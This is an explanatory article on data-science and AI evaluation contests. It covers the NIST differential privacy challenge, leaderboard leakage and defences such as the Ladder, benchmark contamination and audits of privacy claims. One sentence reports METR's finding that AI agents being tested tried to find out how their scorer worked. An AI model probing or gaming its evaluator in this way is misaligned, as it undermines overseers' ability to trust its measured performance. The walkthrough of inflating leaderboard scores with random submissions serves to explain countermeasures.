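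Finally, the program generates synthetic records whose counts match the model's as closely as whole numbers allow. Sampling the records independently from the model would add more random error.

The privacy proof is short because only the two rounds of noisy counting use the sequestered data. Every later step uses only the noisy counts, and further processing cannot weaken a differential privacy guarantee. Choosing the tables used no privacy budget because the Colorado data counted as public. McKenna and colleagues later found that a version without the Colorado data would also have won.

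### The results

The final scores of match 3 appeared on May 23, 2019, on HeroX's public page for the contest, *NIST Differential Privacy Synthetic Data Challenge*. The table also shows the same teams' results from earlier matches. A dash means the team has no final score for that match.

| Team | Approach | Match 1 | Match 2 | Match 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMcKenna | Marginals with a graphical model | 664,623 | 639,887 | 902,307 |
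| DPSyn | Marginals | 736,780 | 705,843 | 870,097 |
| PrivBayes | Bayesian network (a kind of graphical model) | 82,414 | 641,671 | 823,513 |
| Gardn999 | Marginals | – | 604,066 | 768,802 |
| UCLANESL | Generative adversarial network | 93,955 | – | 541,494 |
| pfr | Marginals | 781,953 | 748,427 | – |

Scores from different matches aren't comparable, because the data, the privacy budgets and the scoring all changed. Ridgeway and colleagues say that scores improved during the contest, but the three leading teams of match 1 all scored lower in match 2, when ε was smaller, and every team that stayed for match 3 scored higher when ε rose again. Changes in rank are better evidence of improvement. PrivBayes came last in match 1 and third in the other two, while RMcKenna rose from fourth in match 2 to first in match 3.

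The five teams in match 3 ranked in the same order at every privacy budget (ε), according to the errors McKenna and colleagues report. The winner's average error, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.13 at ε = 0.3, 0.09 at ε = 1 and 0.08 at ε = 8. Its victory didn't depend on the income score, because it had the smallest error on the marginal and conjunction tests at every ε. DPSyn did better on income at two of the three levels.

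Simple methods did better than the organisers expected. John Gardner, a member of the Topcoder community with no research affiliation, took fourth place with the simplest program. It grouped related columns, counted each combination of values, added noise to the counts, set small counts to zero and drew records from the remaining counts.

The fifth-place team, UCLANESL, did much worse with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN trains one network to produce artificial records and a second to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. To make this private, UCLANESL added noise to every update of the second network and stopped training when the privacy budget ran out. Its average error at ε = 8 was 0.34, more than twice the winner's error at ε = 0.3. Ridgeway and colleagues suggest that marginals may suit the patterns in tables, while neural networks may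 suit images and sound. That is plausible, but this result comes from only one GAN. Bowen and Snoke mention a second, which the contest's staff could not get to run.

The team pfr, listed as jonathanps in the official results, won the first two matches, beating RMcKenna by more than 100,000 points each time, but did not enter match 3. Bowen and Snoke think the team had designed its method around the scoring of match 1 and didn't want to adapt it to new data and a new score. Without pfr in match 3, the results don't show whether NIST-MST was better than pfr's method. The team did not publish its code, so other researchers can't easily run that comparison themselves. Bowen and Snoke did re-analyse the contest's synthetic data with other accuracy measures.

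### What went wrong

Few people took part. Between 80 and 107 people registered for each match, but only 20 were active in match 1 and 15 in each of the others. A typical Topcoder contest of this kind attracts about 50 data scientists. The organisers concluded that they had overestimated how many people could solve the problem, and that social media advertising may not reach specialists in differential privacy. The rules also required the captain of a prize-winning team to be a US citizen or permanent resident.

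Some of these teams then dropped out for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas. In match 1, nine teams passed pre-screening, seven sent in code and five received a final score. Topcoder gave up on at least one program after 100 attempts to run it, and two others needed between 3 and 15 attempts at each ε. In match 2, one program failed on every run with the 2006 data. Topcoder did the final scoring mainly on a single laptop, and many prototypes were designed for a different or more powerful machine. Ridgeway and colleagues recommend that organisers publish the specifications of the judging computer, let teams test their code on it before the deadline and set a time limit for running the code.

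Topcoder's rules for match 1 required a score above 250,000 for a prize, but only three of the five teams reached it. After seeing the results, the organisers dropped the requirement to keep teams in the contest and award as many prizes as possible. They set a nominal threshold of 10,000 for match 2. Dropping the requirement did not change the match 1 ranking and added only $3,000 in prizes, paid to UCLANESL and PrivBayes. Both teams came back, and PrivBayes won $15,000 in third-place prizes in the next two matches.

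The privacy review was the hardest part of the contest to run. In match 2, nine teams advanced to the final stage but only six passed the review, four of them after the full panel discussed their entries. Without the review, the three rejected entries could have competed for prizes, perhaps with an advantage, because a generator that violates differential privacy can usually copy the real data more closely.

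The reviewers also made mistakes. In one case, a misleading function name led them to report a privacy violation that wasn't there. Ridgeway and colleagues recommend letting teams answer questions before the reviewers decide, as academic conferences do. They would also let teams fix small bugs and have their programs scored again. An automated test could serve as a second check, but it would have to treat crashes carefully. An input that crashes a program technically counts as a privacy violation, though it isn't the kind of flaw such a contest is meant to find.

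A differentially private generator has to use randomness, so its scores should vary a little from run to run, but some entries in match 2 got exactly the same score every time. Ridgeway and colleagues are inconsistent about what happened to these entries. In one passage, they write that the entries that appeared deterministic failed the privacy review. In another, they write that Gardn999's entry produced exactly repeated scores and passed after the whole panel discussed it. A fixed random seed might be an innocent explanation for the repeated scores, because a user could replace it before applying the program to real data. The inconsistency matters because Gardn999 won prizes in both match 2 and match 3.

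The schedule made all of this harder. The experts had about three weeks to review the entries while the organisers prepared the next match, and a federal government shutdown during the contest delayed the prizes. Ridgeway and colleagues think three months per match would have been better, with dates that suit the academic year.

They also regret that Topcoder and HeroX reported the total number of uploads (61 in match 1, 93 in match 2 and 61 in match 3) but not how many came from each team. Without those figures, the organisers could not study how the teams developed their methods, including how much they relied on leaderboard feedback.

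## Hidden test data and how it leaks

In every contest with hidden test data, each leaderboard score gives entrants a little information about those data. How much harm this does depends mostly on the size of the test set and the number of scores the organiser publishes.

### Three degrees of hiding

Some organisers withhold only the labels (the correct answers). Entrants download the test items, run their methods on their own computers and upload predictions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes this as the typical arrangement in machine learning contests, such as those on Kaggle. The organiser doesn't have to run entrants' code, but entrants can study the test items and could label some by hand.

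Other organisers withhold the data as well. Entrants submit programs, and the organiser runs them on the withheld data. Copies of the data may still exist elsewhere, as with the public census records in NIST's last final.

The strictest organisers use data that has never left the institution holding it. AI Measurement Science (AIMS), a group at Stanford University, opened a contest of this kind on September 1, 2026. In AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, entrants write programs that predict whether an AI system answered a benchmark question correctly. The contest platform runs the programs on recorded answers that it has never released.

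Many organisers also split the hidden data in two. Kaggle uses one part of the test set for the public leaderboard and the other for the final ranking. Entrants see no scores on the final part until the contest closes, so they can't adjust their entries to it. Blum and Hardt point out that this doesn't make the public leaderboard more accurate, and many Kaggle users have reported on its forums that public scores were inflated. To counter this, Kaggle mainly limits how often a team can submit and, to some extent, how many digits of the score it sees.

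### What a published score reveals

Suppose a test has n items and an entry's score is the share it gets right. The entry also has a true score, which is the share it would get right on an endless supply of similar items. The two differ by luck. For one entry chosen without any knowledge of the test, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of a gap larger than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). For k such entries, the chance that at least one has a gap that large is at most k times as great. If we set this chance to β and solve for ε, we find that with probability at least 1 − β all k scores lie within

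√( ln(2k/β) / (2n) )

of their true values.

With β = 0.05, the limit is 2.3 percentage points for 1,000 entries on a 10,000-item test, and 25 points for 10,000 entries on a 100-item test. Nearly all of the difference comes from the size of the test. Even a single entry can be off by up to 14 points on 100 items. The number of entries matters much less because it appears inside a logarithm.

This holds only if entrants fix all k entries before seeing any scores. Entries in a real contest are adaptive, because teams look at their last score before changing their next entry.

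An entrant who knows nothing about the subject can still raise their public score on a test with 10,000 yes/no labels. The entrant uploads 400 sets of random answers, each of which scores about 50 percent, give or take half a point. Whenever a set scores below 50 percent, the entrant swaps all its yes and no answers, which turns a score of 49.6 into 50.4. The 400 sets now average about 50.4 percent. The entrant then takes a majority vote of the sets on each label and uploads the result. The vote adds up the small advantages while most of the random errors cancel out, so the public score rises to about 56 percent, although the entrant would still be right only half the time on new data.

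The formula for fixed entries would have allowed an error of only 2.2 points here. It fails because the last entry depends on the 400 scores before it. While the gain is small, it is roughly √(k/n)/π for k entries and n labels, so it grows with the square root of the number of entries. With 10,000 random sets, the vote would score about 79 percent. With 400 sets and a test of only 100 labels, it would score about 94 percent.

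Showing fewer digits gives only limited protection. If the leaderboard in the example rounded scores to whole percentages, about a third of the random sets would still show something other than 50, and the entrant could use those. Few teams would do this on purpose, but a team that keeps only the changes that raise its public score is doing a milder version of it.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a rule for when to show a team a new score. The organiser chooses a step size, say 2 points. If a new entry beats the team's previous best by more than the step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it keeps showing the old score.

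In the example, the first random set would show 50 percent. Another set would have to score more than 52 percent to change that, four standard deviations above average, so the other 399 would almost certainly show 50 percent as well. The entrant could not tell which sets to swap, so the majority vote would gain nothing.

The proof works by counting the score histories a team could see. Scores run from 0 to 1 and every change exceeds the step η, so the displayed score can change only about 1/η times. A short list of when it changed, and to what, describes everything the team has seen. This limits the number of possible histories, and each one leads to a particular next entry. Blum and Hardt apply the formula for fixed entries to all the entries that could arise in this way, and find that the Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas the error of an ordinary leaderboard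 can grow with √k. They also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than √(log(k)/n).

The guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 10,000 labels, 400 entries and the best choice of step, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees with 95 percent confidence only that the displayed best score is within about 16 points of the truth. The majority vote gained 6 points on an unprotected leaderboard. The guarantee is more useful when there are many entries. With 10,000 entries, the limit rises only to about 17 points, while the vote's gain rises to 29.

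Blum and Hardt's experiments are better evidence that the method works in practice. They attacked an ordinary leaderboard and the Ladder with entries designed to create as much error as possible. The ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate as the number of entries grew, but the Ladder's scores were only slightly off. They then replayed the real entries from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's. Teams had hardly overfitted in that contest, so this experiment shows that the Ladder does little harm in such cases but doesn't show whether it would help when overfitting is severe.

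Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness to the method. Its guaranteed error then shrinks with n^0.4 instead of the cube root of n, so halving the error takes between five and six times as much test data rather than eight times. He also showed that any further improvement would solve a more general problem that researchers had failed to solve for years.

This protection reduces the feedback teams get. A team that makes a real improvement of half a point may see no change on the leaderboard and drop the idea.

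### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses the same problem for data analysis in general. A holdout is data that an analyst sets aside to check results, and it normally becomes less trustworthy with each use. The paper's method, Thresholdout, lets the analyst use one holdout many times.

In a contest, it would work roughly as follows. Suppose an entry scores 72 percent on the provisional data, which the team can see. The organiser's program compares this with the entry's score on the hidden data. If the two are close, the program reports only that they agree. If they are far apart, the team has overfitted, and the program returns an estimate of the true score with random noise added. Most entries that have not overfitted therefore reveal only one bit of information about the hidden data.

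The guarantee comes from differential privacy, applied here to test items instead of people. If replacing one hidden item barely changes the probabilities of the program's answers, a team can learn little about that item, because it knows the hidden data only through those answers. The team therefore can't fit its next entry closely to the item. The guarantee still holds when a team bases each question on earlier answers, though it weakens as the number of questions grows.

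Corrections use up more of this protection than confirmations, which use up little. Dwork and colleagues show that the number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than n². A limit of this kind is needed because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive questions from an analyst who is trying to break it. The Ladder avoids the problem because it tries to give an accurate score only for a team's best entry.

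Both methods assume that the test items are independent draws from the population of data on which people will later use the winning entry, so neither helps if the hidden data come from a different population.

### How much overfitting contests have produced

The 400 random guesses show how an entrant could overfit. Two 2019 studies of past work by researchers and contestants both found less overfitting than the theory allows.

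*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle contests. The two scores were close in most contests, whereas entries fitted to the public part of the test should have done clearly worse on the final part. The exceptions tended to have small test sets, or public and final parts that were not random samples of the same data.

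In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used for years, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test. But the models kept almost the same order, and gains on the old tests went with even larger gains on the new ones. If years of reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new images were slightly harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet gap to a bias in how the new images had been chosen, and estimated that correcting for it left a gap of only about 3.6 points.

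This is good evidence that ordinary competitors rarely make a large test unreliable, but it is weaker evidence for AI safety contests, where expert labelling or resource-intensive attacks may keep the test small. Kaggle entrants also had little reason to inflate their public scores, because the prizes depended on the final part.

The ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that solve abstract visual puzzles, relied on a small hidden test that stayed in use for a long time. In *ARC Prize 2024*, the organisers (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) report that four contests had used the same 100 hidden tasks and had given entrants about 10,000 scores on them. For these numbers, the formula gives an error of up to 25 points, assuming that nobody adjusted an entry after seeing a score. That figure is a worst case and doesn't show that any particular result was inflated. The organisers considered the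 risk serious, and for the next version of the puzzles they made separate hidden sets for the leaderboard and the final ranking.

A more recent contest shows that a narrow lead on a leaderboard can mean little. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* describes the contest, in which teams used three household surveys to predict poverty in three newer ones. Teams received scores on data from 2015 to 2018 during the contest and saw their scores on data from 2022 only at the end. Each team had to choose one final entry. Teams that did well on the leaderboard often did well in the final, but small leads frequently vanished or reversed. Nearly half of the participants didn't choose the entry that would have scored highest in the final. Of those who could have finished in the top ten with their best entry, only one did.

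Overfitting to the leaderboard may explain part of this, but the pandemic came between the two sets of data and could have changed how jobs, housing and poverty were related. Many models predicted that poverty would fall, but it rose. The figure of nearly half also makes the teams' judgment look worse than it was. A team choosing among ten equally good entries would, nine times out of ten, miss the one that happened to score best in the final.

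The World Bank's final data were useful because they came from a different period. If an organiser splits one dataset at random, the hidden part can be secret and still too similar to the development data. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that methods for finding damaged buildings still have difficulty with disasters and regions absent from their training data. Hidden test images from the same hurricane as the development images would not reveal this difficulty.

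### Leaks that bypass the leaderboard

Entrants can learn about a test without a leaderboard if the organiser took it from a public source. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues, 2025) describes four rounds of contests, held from 2020 to 2023, in training image models with very little data. For one task, the organisers took small random samples of ImageNet for training and testing, and withheld the test labels. Since most of ImageNet is available with its labels, a team could have trained on the images left out or tried to look up the answers. The rules banned outside data, and the organisers ranked only entries that came with a technical report, which they used to check the method. Checking a report can reveal that a team misunderstood the rules, but is less likely to catch a team that lies. For other tasks, the organisers avoided the problem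 by using images of basketball games from a company's private collection.

The same contests limited how many times each entrant could get a score on the test set, but the organisers saw signs that some entrants had registered more than once to get around the limit. They couldn't prove it and took no action. Extra accounts also weaken the Ladder, which in its simplest form keeps a separate record for each team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a more cautious version that keeps one record for each rank on the leaderboard instead of each team, so that opening more accounts brings no advantage. AIMS instead uses registration rules that ask for the name, affiliation and accounts of every team member and let each person join only one team.

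Test data can leak through language models, and entrants may not know it. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and the text can include test questions with their answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by writing a new set of school mathematics problems to match a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, although many of the leading models showed little sign of overfitting. This is a problem for a contest because two teams may build on different language models, only one of which was trained on the test. Withholding the answers after they have been online for years doesn't fix this.

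A sponsor can also have access to test data that other entrants lack. Epoch AI, a research organisation, created FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that it kept from the public. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, far more than any earlier model. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and admitted it should have been more open about the arrangement, including with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It also began preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

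When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 percent of the problems. The earlier result came from a different version of the model, with more computing power and a somewhat different set of problems. The difference between the results therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI misused its access, but outsiders could not rule that out. An organiser can prevent such doubts by keeping the final test from its sponsors as well, or by barring any sponsor with access from the ranking.

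Organisers may also have to protect the scoring program. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents being tested had tried to find out how their scorer worked.

### SimulacraBench

SimulacraBench, a competition NeurIPS accepted for 2026, was designed to prevent most of these leaks. It tests how well AI can predict people's survey answers. It doesn't test privacy techniques, but its organisers had to protect the respondents' privacy to hold it.

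Aid organisations are interested in simulated answers because surveys in crises are slow and expensive, and many people skip questions or can't be reached again. MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues warn in *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?* that a simulated answer can sound plausible but be wrong, and that a model may make everyone's answers resemble the average. They work for the United Nations and Stanford University, which run the contest with the World Bank.

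The hidden data come from surveys the agencies never released. The contest's website, SimulacraBench's *Benchmarking AI's Ability to Augment Development Data*, lists three surveys: 10,300 responses from Syrian refugee households in four countries, 19,800 from adults in ten countries about religion and vaccination, and 6,900 from job seekers, mostly in South Africa. The website gives a total of 14 countries, but MacLennan and colleagues mention four survey programmes and 15 countries, so the plan may have changed.

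Entrants never receive real respondents' answers. They get the wording of each question, the permitted answers, and a program that generates practice data in the right format but with invented patterns. They also get the scoring program, so they can check that their code runs. The organisers then run the submitted code on the real answers, with no internet connection. For each respondent, the code can use a few known answers and has to predict the others. Entrants get back a single score and the running time.

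The score depends on the logarithm of the probability that the entry gave to each person's actual answer, which rewards entries for stating their uncertainty accurately. Suppose 70 percent of a group would answer yes to a question. An entry that gives yes a probability of 70 percent has an average penalty of 0.61 per person, while one that gives it 99 percent has an average penalty of 1.39, because every no adds a large penalty. The organisers rescale the result so that an entry scores 0 if it only reproduces the overall share of each answer, and 1 if it predicts every answer perfectly.

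This design protects the respondents far better than the Netflix Prize or an ordinary Kaggle contest would. It also makes it very unlikely that a language model has memorised the answers, though a model may have been trained on published reports about similar groups of people. Scores still leak information. Since the practice data contain no real patterns, teams can learn about the actual respondents only from their scores, so they have a strong reason to submit often. The large number of respondents limits how much each score reveals, but the formula for fixed entries doesn't apply directly, because a logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

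The contest opened on August 18, 2026, and accepts development entries until November 13, so it has no final results yet. A recent US study gives some idea of how difficult the task is. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Pew Research Center, 2026) used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate the respondents of three polls. The simulated results differed from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average, and by 16 points among Republicans and people who lean Republican. Pew compared the overall percentages for each question, whereas SimulacraBench scores predictions for individual people, so an entry could get the percentages right and still score close to zero.

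## What a fixed privacy budget makes equal

Hidden test data stop entrants from fitting a method to the test, but an easier way to win a privacy contest is to give up some privacy. On NIST's leaderboard, for example, a copy of the real data would have got a perfect score. Accuracy scores therefore mean little unless every method gives the same protection.

Smaller differences in privacy can mislead too. McKenna and colleagues report that in the last match of NIST's 2018–2019 contest, DPSyn had a smaller error than PrivBayes at every privacy budget. But DPSyn's error at ε = 0.3 was 0.18, while PrivBayes's error at ε = 8 was 0.15, so comparing only those two results would make PrivBayes look like the better method.

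An organiser could instead fix the accuracy and rank entries by the ε they need. Fixing ε is easier, because the user sets it before the program runs and a proof can show that the program satisfies it. Proofs about accuracy are much less useful. Li, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *DPSyn*, describe the contest from the viewpoint of the team that came second in all three matches. They write that algorithms with a theorem about their accuracy often do badly in practice, while those that do well tend to have no meaningful theorem.

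### Spending the budget

Suppose a hospital network wants to publish 10 tables of patient counts with a total privacy budget of ε = 1. Each patient falls into exactly one cell of each table, so adding or removing a patient changes one count per table by 1. The network can protect a table by adding noise from a Laplace distribution to every cell. The scale of the distribution, which is also the average size of the error, must be 1 divided by the part of the budget spent on that table.

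The ε values of separate releases add up. If the network splits its budget of ε = 1 evenly across 10 tables, each table gets ε = 0.1 and noise with a scale of 10. With 100 tables, each gets ε = 0.01 and noise with a scale of 100.

An average error of 100 is only 0.2 percent of the count in a cell of 50,000 patients, but it is ten times the count in a cell of 10, where the published number will be negative about 45 percent of the time. In a talk on their guidelines, Near and colleagues list this as a hazard of differential privacy, because noise has a bigger impact on small groups and so can create or amplify systemic bias.

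A generator's designer therefore has to decide which tables to measure. The census data in NIST's last match had 98 columns, which make 4,753 pairs. Li and colleagues thought that measuring every pair would add too much noise to each table, so they divided the columns into four groups with little correlation between groups and measured tables only within each group.

If the guarantee allows a small failure probability δ, designers can also reduce the noise needed for many tables under the same budget by using Gaussian noise. It grows with the square root of the number of tables, while Laplace noise grows in direct proportion. At ε = 1 and the contest's δ of about 2 in a trillion, the standard deviation for 100 tables is about 74 with Gaussian noise and 141 with Laplace noise. For 10 tables, Laplace noise is better, at 14 against 23. Li and colleagues found that the two methods perform equally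 well at somewhere between 18 and 28 tables, depending on the privacy settings.

A tighter privacy proof can also improve accuracy. McKenna and colleagues say that mathematicians have since found tighter ways to add up the privacy loss across repeated uses of Gaussian noise, so the same program could now satisfy the same ε with typically 10 to 20 percent less noise. A contest should reward that kind of improvement, because the people in the data keep the same privacy guarantee.

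### What the same ε leaves unequal

Two entries can both satisfy ε = 1 and still protect people differently, or start with different advantages.

The guarantee may cover only one row of the table, even when a person has several. Each row in the San Francisco fire department data records one vehicle's response to one call, so a single emergency can fill several rows. If a guarantee of ε = 1 covers each row, a person with three rows has a guarantee of only ε = 3, and the limit on the change in probability rises from a factor of 2.7 to about 20. O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit*, a chapter for practitioners, warns that the unit a guarantee protects may not correspond to an individual. According to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a guide from the compliance company Captain Compliance, NIST prefers guarantees that cover all of a person's data. NIST's next contest, DrivenData's *Differential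 Privacy Temporal Map Challenge*, dealt with this issue directly, since one person could contribute a sequence of events at different places and times.

Datasets that differ in one person's data also have two definitions. Under the first, one dataset has an extra record; under the second, both have the same number of records, but one record is changed. Changing a record can lower one count and raise another, so Li and colleagues give the sensitivity of a table of counts as 1 under the first definition and 2 under the second. With Laplace noise, a team that uses the second definition has to add twice as much noise for the same ε. An organiser who doesn't specify the definition therefore favours teams that choose the first.

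The size of δ also matters. If the network with 100 tables raised δ from 2 in a trillion to 1 in 100,000, the standard deviation of its Gaussian noise would fall from 74 to 49. But the larger δ would also permit a program that publishes each person's full record with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Run on a table the size of Colorado's, with 661,000 people, that program would expose six or seven people on average. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper about the 2020 US census, says that people often misinterpret δ.

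Tuning on private data can cause privacy loss that the stated ε leaves out. If a team tries 20 settings at ε = 1 each and reports only the last run, the total privacy loss could be as high as ε = 20, the sum over all the runs. NIST avoided this by treating the provisional data as public. Li and colleagues merged rare values in a column if their noisy counts were below a threshold, which was never less than 800. They could choose that threshold without using any of their privacy budget, but a hospital with no public data to practise on would have to use some of its budget on such experiments or guess.

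Computing time can also differ greatly, and NIST's scoring ignored it. Ridgeway and colleagues report that most programs took about 30 minutes to generate a dataset on one processor core, but the generative adversarial networks needed more resources, so Topcoder also ran them in the cloud. A time limit would make the comparison fairer, but it can exclude a method practical for an agency that publishes data once a year.

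Finally, one team may know more about the data than another. Li et al. and McKenna et al. both used the public documentation of the 1940 census to remove impossible values, which reduced the number of possible education codes from 100 to 13. This uses no privacy budget, because the documentation reveals nothing about the people in the sequestered data.

### How much did public information help the winner?

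The winning program, NIST-MST, used the Colorado data to decide which tables to measure in the sequestered data. McKenna and colleagues later wrote a more general version, MST, that chooses the tables using the private data, which uses part of the privacy budget.

MST first takes noisy counts of each column separately. It uses these to estimate the joint table for every pair of columns, as if the two columns were unrelated, and compares the estimate with the real table. A large difference means the pair is worth measuring. MST then picks pairs at random, favouring those with large differences, until it has linked all the columns in a tree. The randomness limits how much any choice can reveal about one person.

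The selection takes a third of the budget, measured in the units used to add up Gaussian noise. NIST-MST divided the whole budget between two rounds of counting. If MST divides the remaining two thirds equally between the same rounds, the basic noise in each rises by about 22 percent.

| ε | NIST-MST error | MST error | DPSyn error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
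| 8 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The two versions never differ by more than 0.01, overall or on any of the three kinds of score. MST does slightly better at ε = 0.3, probably because it measures mostly pairs of columns, while NIST-MST also spreads the small budget over many three-column tables.

These small differences suggest that choosing tables from public data gave the winner little advantage, but the test has weaknesses. The team did the scoring themselves after NIST had released the final data, so MST was not tested on hidden data. The version they scored still gave extra weight to the table for sex, city and wages, and apparently kept the simplified wage column that they had designed by studying Colorado, so it removed only part of the benefit of public information.

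### The dispute over real data

Li and colleagues think that knowledge of the data mattered a great deal, and they spent much of their own time finding and using it. They write that when a contest uses real data, the results often depend more on how well a team does this than on how well its algorithm works.

For the fire department data, the team noticed that ten columns recorded times within the same incident. Topcoder's scoring divided the years from 2000 to 2018 into 100 periods of about two months, so all ten times nearly always fell into the same period. The team could treat them as one column and separately record which times were missing. In the census data, some facts appeared in both a detailed and a general column. The team generated only the detailed column and filled in the general one from public code lists.

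They suggest that future contests use randomly generated test data. The organiser would publish the process that generates the data, to give every team the same background knowledge, but keep its random choices secret. Nobody could then know in advance which columns were related, and teams could concentrate on their algorithms.

Ridgeway and colleagues had argued two months earlier, in April 2021, that real data may be a much more valuable test because data about people contain strong patterns that a method can use to perform much better. Results on real data are also easier for the public to understand.

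Both sides have a point, because they want to learn different things from the contest. A hospital network has code lists and staff who know what its columns mean, so it needs a method that can use such knowledge. Li and colleagues themselves say that public background information is often available in practice. A researcher who wants to know why one algorithm beat another needs to separate the algorithm's effect from that of the hours its team spent studying fire calls. Random data would make this possible, but a generator that wins on random data might do worse on patient records, where the relationships between columns are far from random.

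An organiser could keep the real data and publish one prepared version of the columns for all teams to use. Alternatively, it could run the final programs, unchanged, on a real table with different columns. Methods that rely on manual preparation would then lose their advantage, while the test would still contain patterns found in real data.

### How to check a claimed ε

An organiser can check a claimed ε by reading the proof, reviewing the code or running a statistical audit. A proof covers every possible dataset for the algorithm described in the paper, but the code may not match that algorithm.

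Reviewers can compare the code with the proof. NIST's experts caught a variety of subtle mistakes this way, but when the code was complicated, they found it hard to be confident that they had caught them all. Some errors are very hard to spot by reading the code. In *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy*, Mironov (2012) showed that because computers store numbers with limited precision, ordinary code for Laplace noise can produce certain values only if a particular record is present. The formula in such a program is correct, but an attacker who sees one of those values learns that the record is present, which the proof seemed to rule out.

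In a statistical audit, the auditor prepares two datasets that differ by one record, runs the program many times on each, and looks for a feature of the output that occurs more often when the record is present. If the program claims ε = 1 with δ near zero, a feature that appears in 10 percent of runs without the record may appear in at most 27 percent of runs with it. If the auditor does 1,000 runs on each dataset and finds the feature in 100 runs without the record and 600 runs with it, the ratio of 6 would require an ε of about 1.8. Even after a generous allowance for chance, ε must be at least 1.5, so the claim of ε = 1 is false.

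Passing an audit does not prove that a program is as private as claimed, because the definition applies to every pair of datasets and every set of outputs, and an auditor can try only a few. A leak might affect only records with a rare combination of values, or occur only once in a million runs.

Loose guarantees also take far more runs to refute. At ε = 8, the auditor has to show that a feature is more than 2,981 times as likely with the record as without it. Even if the feature always appears with the record and never without it, the auditor needs about 9,000 runs without the record to show this with 95 percent confidence. At 30 minutes per run, that is about six months on one processor core. At ε = 1, nine such runs would be enough under the same conditions.

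Audits have nevertheless found serious errors. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited a published program for training neural networks and showed that its true ε was at least 2.79, not the stated 0.21. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) examined six versions of one synthetic data generator, three of them by members of the team that invented it. All six leaked more than their stated privacy levels allowed, and none matched the accuracy in the original paper. An organiser who accepted the stated ε of these programs would be comparing methods with different and unknown levels of privacy.

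NIST's guidelines, which Near and colleagues completed in March 2025 after a December 2023 draft, address such problems. In announcing the final version, NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone, and says that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well. The guidelines use a pyramid to organise the factors a buyer should consider, and describe common mistakes, called privacy hazards. One hazard is forgetting that differential privacy protects what an organisation publishes, but not necessarily the original records if someone breaks into the server. A contest organiser who stores sequestered data has the same problem.

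### Distance thresholds instead of a privacy budget

Some contests measure the privacy of the finished data instead of requiring a proof. The MOSTLY AI Prize of 2025 rejected entries whose rows were significantly closer to the released records than to the unreleased ones. It consisted of two $50,000 contests, one using ordinary tables and the other using sequences such as a customer's transactions over time.

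Entrants needed a GitHub account that was older than the contest, which made it harder to enter under several names. To appear on the leaderboard, they also had to meet minimum levels of privacy and accuracy, according to a company representative in Tech.eu's *MOSTLY AI launches $100K challenge to advance synthetic data innovation* (2025). Entries closed on July 3, and the winners were due to be announced on July 9, according to insideHPC's *MOSTLY AI Launches $100K Synthetic Data Prize* (2025). Privacy also counted in the final judging, according to a participant's project page copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms, which lists it as one of five factors, along with accuracy, ease of use, computing efficiency and generalisability.

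The same participant reported an accuracy of 98.1 for an entry in the ordinary table contest, made with one of MOSTLY AI's own models. In that entry, 51.0 percent of the synthetic rows were closer to a training record than to an unreleased one. A generator that has memorised nothing should score about 50 percent if the two sets of records are the same size. By these figures, which are the entrant's own and not official results, an entry might come within about one percentage point of that ideal.

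Such a score can hide serious leaks because it is an average. Suppose a generator produces 100,000 rows, copies 100 unusual patients exactly and leaks nothing about anyone else. The share rises only from 50 to 50.05 percent, and chance alone would typically move it by three times as much. The entry would pass this test despite exposing 100 patients' records. A separate search for exact copies would find them, but not if the generator changed one unimportant value in each copy.

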